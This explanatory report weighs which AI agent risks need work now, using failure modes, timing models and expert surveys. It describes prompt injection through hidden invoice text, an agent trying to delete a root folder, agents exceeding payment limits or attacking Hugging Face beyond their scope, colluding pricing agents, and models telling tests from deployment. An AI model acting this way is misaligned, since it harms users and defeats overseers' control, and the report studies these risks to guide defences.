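# Which risks from AI agents need attention now, and which can wait

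## AI agents, how they fail, and what makes a risk urgent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices. Some agent failures already cause people to lose money or data. Others have been seen only in laboratories, or have been predicted but not observed. The companies, universities and governments that could prevent these failures have limited staff and money, so they have to decide which to work on now and which to leave for later.

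### What an agent is

An assistant might be able to read its owner's email, search the web and make payments. The owner types, "Pay the plumber if the bill looks right." The assistant relies on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, and ordinary software around the model runs the search and returns the plumber's email as text. The model then requests a web search on local prices, receives the results, and outputs a payment order, which the bank carries out. The owner didn't choose any of these three calls. When an AI system calls outside software in this way, it is known as *tool use*.

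A chatbot with the same request could explain how to check a plumber's bill, but the owner would still have to pay it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote. An agent can cause the harm directly, for instance by hacking a website. A person who reads an answer before acting on it is a safeguard, even if an unplanned one, and that safeguard is lost when an agent acts instead.

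Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. To be included in the Index, a system must do most of a task without continuous user input, make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, change its environment as well as read from it, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. Systems meet these criteria to different degrees, and their exposure to failure varies too.

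### How a single agent fails

A *failure mode* is a way a system can go wrong. One example is *prompt injection*, an attack in which an agent treats text it reads, such as a web page, as an instruction. A fraudster could send an agent's owner an invoice with an instruction to pay a different account, hidden in white type on a white background. The model receives both the owner's request and the fraudster's line as text, and has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from material to read. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the attack arrives in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

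*Destructive action through excessive access* happens when an agent deletes, overwrites or gives away something because it has permissions its task doesn't need. The email assistant might erase a year of receipts while tidying the inbox. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers who build agents at IBM. In one case, a cybersecurity team flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine.

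*Acting outside the authorised scope* means doing something that the agent's instructions forbid or don't cover. If the owner allows payments of up to $200 and the assistant pays a $350 bill in two parts, it has acted outside its scope. Removing permissions helps less here, because the assistant needs to be able to pay. Developers typically write such limits as text in the agent's instructions, and one of the IBM developers said these are "not really constraints". OpenAI's agents also acted outside their authorised scope when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

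*Compounding errors* are small mistakes that accumulate over a long task until it fails. For example, an assistant misreads a date, concludes that a bill is overdue, and pays a late fee that wasn't owed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, given that the steps before it went right, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% reliability per step, all 50 steps of a 50-step task succeed about 60% of the time.

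| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

An agent would need about 99.98% reliability at every step to finish 50 steps without a mistake 99% of the time. The formula assumes that nobody repairs an error along the way, so an agent does better than the table shows if it checks its own work or its owner looks in halfway. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers of these products, and 19 raised model inaccuracy, which longer tasks make worse.

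### How agents fail together

A *multi-agent system* is a group of agents that affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. The bill-paying assistant becomes part of one when the plumber uses an agent to send invoices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the resulting failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

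*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules, which have cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull left. A third model described each traffic scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each rule works well alone, so testing either car by itself would not reveal the problem. This lesson does not depend on the age of the model used, GPT-3.5, which is old.

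*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. For example, a thousand assistants trying to buy concert tickets might each reload the ticket site every second until it crashes and none of their owners gets a ticket. Making each agent obedient does not remove this problem, because every assistant was already serving its owner faithfully.

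*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, such as when rival shops' pricing agents all keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues cite algorithmic pricing in the German petrol market as an example.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another, except where decisions must be made in a split second or communication is impractical. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they also get better at pursuing their own side's interests. Someone with a small budget could therefore leave much of miscoordination to general progress, but should not count on that progress to reduce conflict or collusion. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far of multi-agent failures in deployed systems, but they warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at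 once. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

### When a harm arrives and when work must start

*Severity* is how much harm a failure does if it happens, and *likelihood* is how probable the failure is within a stated period. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $100. The period matters because a failure that is very unlikely next year may be close to certain over ten years.

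Severity and likelihood measure the size of a risk, but not how much a given amount of work would reduce it, which is its *tractability*. The email assistant's risk is tractable because taking away its power to delete is easy and effective, though it also makes the assistant less useful. This loss of usefulness is a general problem. Lee and colleagues found that developers often control risks by cutting back the autonomy that makes an agent worth having.

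*Neglectedness* is how little work a risk receives relative to its size. Hammond and colleagues argue that multi-agent risks are neglected, partly because multi-agent systems were rare or ran in closely controlled places such as automated warehouses, and partly because researchers already had enough unsolved problems with single agents. Little safety work on agents of any kind has been published. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they reviewed, though some developers may test without publishing.

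*Lead time* is the time between starting work on a defence and having it in use. *Urgency* is how much is lost by starting work on a risk later instead of now. Urgency is easy to confuse with how soon the harm will arrive, and confusing them leads to bad choices about when to start work.

A later harm can need attention first if its defence takes longer to prepare. Suppose one harm will arrive at the start of 2028 and a software fix that takes three months would stop it. Another will arrive in 2033, and its defence needs seven years of research and standard-setting. Work on the later harm has to start in 2026, while work on the earlier one can wait until the autumn of 2027. Nobody knows such dates in practice, and formal models of timing exist to deal with that uncertainty, but even rough guesses can change which harm to work on first.

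Loss of control is the usual example of a distant harm with a long lead time. In these scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only with extreme effort or losses, if at all. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless judge that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation. They also describe an "evidence dilemma," in which early action may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. A long lead time is therefore a reason to start now only if early work has a fair chance of addressing the right problem.

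A present harm, by contrast, may already have people working on it because it hurts them. If prompt injection empties customers' accounts, the company that sold the agent loses those customers and so has a strong reason to pay engineers to stop it. The developers at IBM reasoned this way, acting more readily on risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or a client's needs, and considering users' privacy and job losses afterwards. We can't tell from 35 people at one company how common this pattern is, but the incentive isn't unique to IBM.

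An extra researcher may therefore achieve more on a harm that falls on outsiders than on a larger one that the seller pays for. This may not always hold, because people can work hard on a problem without solving it. The same developers lacked mature controls and reliable ways to check whether their existing controls were working. Visible harm also attracts effort by itself, so a failure that has not yet caused an incident lacks that push. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) grew by 77% from January to September 2026, and that the growth sped up after its response to the Hugging Face incident.

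### How capable and how widespread agents are in late 2026

How soon a distant risk becomes a present one depends on how fast agents improve and how much companies let them do. The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers measure the length of each task by estimating how long a human expert would need to do it, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from task length. The agent's time horizon is usually the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the horizon was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

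*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports secondhand that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If the trend lasts, a defence that takes two years to develop would face agents that can finish tasks about a hundred times longer than agents could when work on it began.

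Agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On research tasks inside OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeed about half the time is therefore a few hours, far short of a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from similar company data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He may be right about the gap and about how well agents currently do on real work, but their success rate on the longer tasks still more than doubled in seven months.

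The pace could also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a study inside the company. Its main estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure.

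Many companies use AI agents, but mostly in limited ways. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of survey respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. PYMNTS, a trade publication, found in November that 89% of large American companies use agentic AI in some form, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Inc. Russia cites a Deloitte survey of 501 executives in which about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, so most firms have not yet experienced the failures that arise when agents interact at scale in their own operations.

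Some companies have pulled back from letting autonomous agents change live systems after automated checks alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of firms that do this, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. For now, these limits on access reduce the damage that a failing agent can do in many firms, but a firm can lift them by changing a setting, far faster than anyone can build a new defence.

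## When to start work on a risk that has not yet appeared

A defence can take years to build, so if work starts late, the harm may come before the defence is ready. But when nobody has yet seen the failure, people who start early may build a defence against the wrong thing.

Much of the writing on when to start work concerns existential risks, events such as extinction that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Most agent failures are far smaller, but the arguments still apply because they depend on dates, lead times and what people will learn in the meantime, and very little on the size of the harm.

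### Work that gains from waiting and work that doesn't

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how to reduce it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, called this problem nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. In his example, a researcher who spends ten years on one way of making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another risk mattered more, that policy would have worked better than research, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

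Other work is more valuable the earlier it is done. Working out which problem to work on, which Ord calls course setting, is one example, because it helps everyone who comes later choose better problems. Training is more useful early in a career than late. Early recruiting can be the most valuable of all, since recruits bring in further recruits. Ord guessed that one early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred later hours of work.

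Some projects have stages that must happen in order, just as a builder can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord calls this serial depth. A common method for agents to prove who they act for would probably have it, because engineers would draft a standard, a few firms would try it, the engineers would revise it, and then banks and shops would adopt it. Hiring more engineers would shorten some of these stages but not let them all happen at once. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others he described, and the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most.

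Ord expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years away, and cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Some agent failures may be only three or four years away, which is too soon to spend a decade recruiting first. His factors of ten were guesses even for the original problem, so they shouldn't be applied to agents. His way of sorting the work is more useful here. A team that doesn't know which multi-agent failures matter should probably spend its first months finding out and the following months building defences.

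### When nobody knows the date

Ord's reasoning favours delaying specific research when the threat is far away. Uncertainty about when the threat will arrive weakens that conclusion, as Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If a problem might need solving in five years or in thirty, many people will have time to work on it if it takes thirty, but only people working now can help if it takes five.

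Cotton-Barratt's model compares one extra unit of work on AI arriving "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with one on AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years after 2015. The unit's value is the probability of facing that version of the problem times the chance that the unit solves it. To estimate that chance, he assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra year adds about ten times as much in the first case. In general, an extra year raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline.

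Today's work may also be more relevant to one version than the other, so the comparison includes a relevance factor, *n*. If *p* is the probability of facing the problem, the value of extra work on each version is proportional to *p* × *n* / *r*. Dividing the early version's value by the later one's gives their relative value. Researchers at the institute supplied the estimates.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
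|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work each version will receive, later to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work on the early version was therefore estimated to be about three times as valuable, even though the early date was judged far less likely.

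This calculation assumes that work today does not affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that attention to each problem grows exponentially from the work it has already received. Raising the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher until the deadline, whenever that comes. The value of one unit of work therefore depends on the percentage it adds to the work already done. The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later version is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models.

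The estimates vary too widely to settle which side is favored. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and 153 with the highest. Even so, a low probability of early arrival is not enough reason to ignore that possibility, because the small amount of work it will otherwise receive can offset the low probability.

The inputs have also changed since 2015. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts his median for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The model's two periods divide at 2035, so someone who shares his view would put the first ratio much nearer to 1 than to 0.22. At exactly 1, with the other medians unchanged, early work comes out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 and by 3 to 1. But the other medians have probably changed too. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk already focus heavily on early arrival,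 perhaps too heavily, and each person added there achieves less. He still recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival.

### Soon, sudden and sharp

*The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, offers a quicker way to compare risks, which is to favour working on those that are soon, sudden and sharp, other things equal. A risk that comes soon can't be left to later people, who will probably have more resources and understand the problem better. A sudden risk does its damage before the public and governments can react. A sharp risk is unlikely to cause a smaller disaster first that would serve as a warning.

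Agent failures differ widely on these three counts. Prompt injection isn't sharp, because researchers demonstrated it on chatbots years before agents handled money. A fault shared by agents built on the same model could be sudden, since thousands might make the same wrong payment within an hour. Collusion between pricing agents would do damage slowly, so a competition authority that detected it would have time to act.

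Whether a risk needs attention soon depends on the latest date on which work could start and still finish in time. For example, if a harm would arrive in 2033 and the defence against it takes seven years to build, work has to start by 2026.

Small incidents are a reason to wait only if they happen while there is still time to act on them. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a forum essay, includes this among its tests of whether a warning will lead to an effective response. The event must also be likely to happen, and vivid and quick enough for people to notice. The essay concludes that policymakers shouldn't wait for such events. That conclusion is too general for agents, because a firm can learn a lot from the theft of $50 and fix the fault in a week. The case for not waiting is much stronger for failures whose first example could be very large.

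Ord gives no rule for weighing the three properties against one another or against probability. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a training programme's "red team" challenge, describes a hypothetical dispute between one person who puts AI first, as the more probable and sharper risk, and another who puts nuclear war first, as the sooner one. Each can choose weights that produce the answer they already held. The critics also object to how little Ord says about tractability. When nobody knows which risks are more tractable, he would spend on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. The critics traced this rule to an unproved conjecture by Cotton-Barratt. Even if the rule is sound, it is a poor guide here, because agent failures plainly differ in tractability. For example, taking away an assistant's power to delete is much easier than stopping collusion.

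### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of when to control a new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

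Email's early protocols didn't check who had sent a message. This would have been easy to change while only a few universities used them. By the time spam and fraud had made the problem obvious, every mail provider depended on those protocols, and the providers spent decades adding checks on top. Firms are now choosing how their agents will pay one another and prove whom they act for. Those choices will be much harder to change once millions of shops and banks rely on them.

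Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, rather than trying to forecast better. He wanted mistakes to be quick to discover and to have a low *control cost*, the cost of applying a remedy after a decision turns out to be mistaken. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle, because they leave few options open. He also thought that competition makes correction harder, because rivals stop exploring alternatives and rush to pursue the same approach. By his standards, a defence that takes seven years and works only if every bank adopts it is itself a risky project, even when the harm it addresses is real.

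Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in correcting it, but didn't explain how to identify them or give them influence against powerful companies. This omission matters for agents because a firm's agent may leak the data of someone who has no contract with anyone involved.

The dilemma can be overstated. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often succeeded. It worked best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, regulators already knew how to measure the exhaust from a new engine. Control also worked where operators built precaution into the whole system, as in civil aviation, with its backup equipment and strict training. It was slower and more contentious where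 the mechanism of harm was itself new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer. Control was also hard where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, and where the technology, such as artificial intelligence, was too loosely defined to regulate as one thing.

This test gives different results for different risks from agents. Engineers have for decades limited what programs can delete, so the mechanism behind destructive action through excessive access is familiar, and early work on it is unlikely to be misdirected. Conflict and collusion between agents are harder to foresee because they depend on what firms ask their agents to do and how rivals respond. According to the article, regulators often let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, but such a delay is tolerable only if the damage in the meantime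 isn't sudden or irreversible.

### The value of waiting for information

Economists have a precise account of when it is better to wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which deals with decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. In an invented example, a dam would bring a net benefit of 10 but flood a valley worth either 4 or 14, with equal probability. A survey next year will show which. Building now yields 10, which is more than the valley's average value of 9. A planner who waits for the survey can build if the valley is worth 4 and preserve it if it's worth 14, which yields 12 on average. Waiting is therefore better as long as the year's delay costs less than 2.

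This gain, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, depends on two conditions. The dam has to be irreversible, because a planner who could remove it at no cost would build now and remove it later if necessary. The survey results also have to arrive in time to affect the decision.

The value of waiting, which people sometimes cite as a reason to put off safety work, can equally be a reason to put off the risky activity. Arrow and Fisher's result counts against the irreversible step, and with agents that step is often deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. In the 1970s, some biologists feared that the first experiments in recombining DNA could release a dangerous organism. Biologists halted the research during a review, then resumed it under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe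 followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tentatively counts this as a success, but acknowledges that the scientists may have been lucky.

Safety work can be irreversible too, though the loss is usually smaller. Salaries spent on the wrong defence are gone, but the staff can move to another project. A law or an industry standard is harder to undo once companies have built products around it. Bengio and colleagues include this danger of acting early in their "evidence dilemma", which they consider most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

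Unlike Arrow and Fisher's planner, who could count on the survey, people who wait for evidence about agents have no guarantee of getting it. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, so a finding may describe systems that companies have already replaced. Bengio and colleagues also report that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. We may therefore learn less from two more years of testing than we normally would. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive probably won't clear up until it is already happening. Smaller and more frequent agent failures are an exception, since they produce evidence every week.

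### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A harm of size 100 will arrive at some point in the next ten years, and every moment is equally likely. A defence takes three years to build. It averts 50 of the harm if it's well aimed and ready in time, and otherwise averts nothing. Work that begins now has a 60% chance of being misaimed, because people understand the problem poorly, compared with 20% for work that begins in two years.

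A defence started now is ready at the end of year three, and the chance that the harm comes after that is 70%. The expected harm averted is 0.7 × 0.4 × 50 = 14. A defence started in two years is ready at the end of year five, when the chance that the harm is still to come is 50%, so the expected harm averted is 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20. Waiting averts more expected harm, even though it leaves two more years without protection.

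Starting now would be better than waiting if the chance *m* that the early work is misaimed were below about 43%, the break-even point at which 0.7 × (1 − *m*) = 0.5 × 0.8. A longer lead time raises that break-even point.

| Lead time | Ready in time if started now | Ready in time if started in two years | Start now if the chance of misaiming is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 70% | 38% |
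| 3 years | 70% | 50% | 43% |
| 6 years | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 7 years | 30% | 10% | 73% |
| 8 years | 20% | 0% | 100% |

With a six-year lead time, the two options tie at the 60% assumed here. With an eight-year lead time, work that starts in two years can never finish in time, so starting now on even a poor guess is better than waiting. Longer lead times favor starting now because the chance of finishing in time is smaller, so a two-year delay removes a larger share of it.

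The example also puts Ord's three properties on a common scale. "Soon" shortens the ten-year period. If the harm must come within five years, the three-year defence averts 8 when started now and nothing when started in two years. "Sharp" limits what we can learn by waiting. In the original case, waiting is better only if two years bring the chance of misaiming below 44%, which may not happen without small incidents to learn from. The harm in the example is already "sudden", because it strikes all at once. If it built up over several years, a late defence would still avert some of it and waiting would lose less. The example turns the critics' dispute about AI and nuclear war from a disagreement over weights into one over dates and probabilities, which evidence can inform, though it doesn't resolve the dispute.

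### Early work that survives a wrong guess

Most teams have more options than the two considered so far, which were to build the whole defence now or to do nothing for two years.

A team could start now, check after two years whether it is building the right defence, and start again if it is not. Suppose that it can tell by then. There is a 40% chance that the first defence is right, which contributes 14 units of averted harm, and a 60% chance of a restart, which contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 12. The total is 26, compared with 20 for waiting. Waiting came out ahead in the earlier comparison partly because the team could pay for only one attempt. A second attempt is worthwhile if its expected cost is less than the 6 units of extra harm it averts.

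Cheaper preparation can also help. Suppose a small team spends the first two years on parts that any defence would need, such as test environments and agreements with banks, which cuts the remaining lead time from three years to two. The main defence is then ready at the end of year four and averts 0.6 × 0.8 × 50 = 24. The team can do this work without guessing the right design, so it follows Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

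Early research may also produce the information that others are waiting for. In the example, knowledge improves by itself over two years, but often somebody has to run the experiments. If early studies brought the chance of misaiming down to 20% after one year, full work could start a year sooner and would also avert 24. With the preparation as well, the defence would be ready at the end of year three and avert 28, twice as much as the hasty start. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord accepts early research on a specific risk when it shows whether the risk is credible or which part to work on.

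Some measures reduce the need to guess because they help against many failures. A broad measure will usually do less against any one harm than a defence designed for it. Suppose it takes three years to build, averts 15 instead of 50, and has a 10% chance of being misaimed. Started now, it averts 0.7 × 0.9 × 15, or about 9.5, which is less than half of what waiting achieves against the single harm. If it works equally well against three such harms, though, the total is about 28. Whether a broad measure is worth funding therefore depends on how many failures it covers, and three candidates for agents cover quite a few.

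| Measure | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Logging: a record of each tool call and the text that came before it | An investigator can find the web page that carried an injected instruction, or the step where an error began | It prevents nothing by itself, and the logs may hold private data |
| Agent identification: a credential that links an agent to the person or firm responsible for it | A ticket site can limit requests per owner, and a bank knows whom to call about a strange payment | Criminals can steal a credential or operate without one |
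| Reversible actions: backups, drafts and delays before a payment becomes final | An owner can undo a deletion, an injected payment or a purchase outside the agent's limits | Nobody can call back leaked data, and delays make the agent less useful |

If the bill-paying assistant's payments wait a day before they become final, the owner can cancel a bad one, whether the cause was a fraudster's hidden text, a misread date or a bill split to get around the limit. Nobody has to predict which of these will happen. People can also use logs to see which failures are occurring and choose later defences to address them.

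Two different arguments support broad measures. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to miss some incidents, so they recommend several layers of safeguards and the means to absorb and recover from harm. *A Critique of The Precipice* found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and proposes building resilience to an acceptable level before working on specific risks. For agents, the case for broad measures still rests more on reasoning about mechanisms than on measured reductions in harm. These measures would also do little against an agent capable enough to alter its own logs, or against a first failure too large to undo. Early, specific defences have the most to offer against those failures.

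### Designs will change

The usual objection to early work is that it relies on guesses about systems that nobody has built. *Broad Timelines* notes that large language models didn't exist nine years earlier, though Ord makes the point for another purpose. Anyone who designed a defence then around the inner workings of AI systems would have had to guess what kind of system would come. Today's agents may look as dated in 2035 as the systems of that time do now. Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on details of the present world.

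Early work on the systems an agent connects to is arguably less likely to become obsolete when model designs change than work on one model's internals, because those systems change more slowly than the models do. Whatever design replaces today's language models, an agent that pays a plumber will still have to send an order to a bank, and the bank will still be able to check a credential or delay the payment.

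Cotton-Barratt argues that if a harm comes early, it will come from systems much like today's, which people can study now. In the worked example, only a defence started now could be ready for a harm in years four and five. With a 40% chance of good aim, the harm it averts in that period is 0.2 × 0.4 × 50 = 4. If its aim is better for early harms than for late ones, say 70%, the figure rises to 7. A team that starts now should therefore design for an early harm and leave the harms of the 2030s to people who will know what agents look like by then.

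A team that waits two years to start will still have to guess what agents will look like when its defence is ready, and if designs keep changing at the present rate, its guess may be no better than one made today. The assumed fall from 60% to 20% holds only for problems that people come to understand faster than the systems change. Some developers tie their measures to abilities they specify in advance instead of to a date. This works only if the measures take less time to prepare than the harm takes to appear after the ability does.

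The objection still has some force against early work that is hard to abandon. Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Cotton-Barratt observed that someone who rightly prepares for a 1% chance will look foolish in most of the other 99 cases, and Ord worries that a famous forecast date will pass uneventfully and discredit everyone associated with it. Early rules carry a larger risk because, unlike a research project, a legal requirement may stay in force for years after the design it assumed disappears. An early rule should at least come with a review date.

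## What expert surveys rank first

Deciding when to start work on a defence requires estimating how likely the harm is and how much the work would help. Nobody has measured either for most agent failures, so researchers have asked specialists, including in two large surveys in 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm 24 AI risks would do by 2030. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, asked 53 experts to judge 105 areas of research by importance and tractability. The smaller panel rated multi-agent research highly, but the larger panel did not place multi-agent risks in its top five. Most of that difference probably comes from the surveys asking different questions.

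### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without meeting. Between rounds, each expert sees the others' answers and reasons, with names removed, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panellist to sway the rest, and repeating the questions helps clear up disagreements that arise only because experts understood a question differently.

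One panellist first rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to multi-agent risks, then changed the rating to highly vulnerable after reading the other comments. The panellist reasoned that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools, and that those tools can pool private records or repeat one another's mistakes.

The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Universities employed about 45% of those who named their type of employer. Only nine experts worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

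The 24 risks came from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that sorts 1,725 documented risks into categories. Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of self-declared experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The full scale covers ten types of harm, three of which appear here.

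| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
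| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, required panellists to rate each risk at the highest level reached by any type of harm it could cause, so a catastrophe in this study need not involve deaths.

Panellists rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they worried that a specific budget would anchor people on a number nobody could interpret. With so little detail, panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

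### What the panel put at the top

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
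| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system's own aims or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A biological weapon designed with an AI system's help could belong to either category, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The half-point difference between the two is also far smaller than the uncertainty in each figure, so the panel did not clearly establish which is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

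Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Two of those five, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), were not among the five risks with the highest mean severity. The order therefore depends on whether one ranks the risks by mean severity or by the chance of catastrophe.

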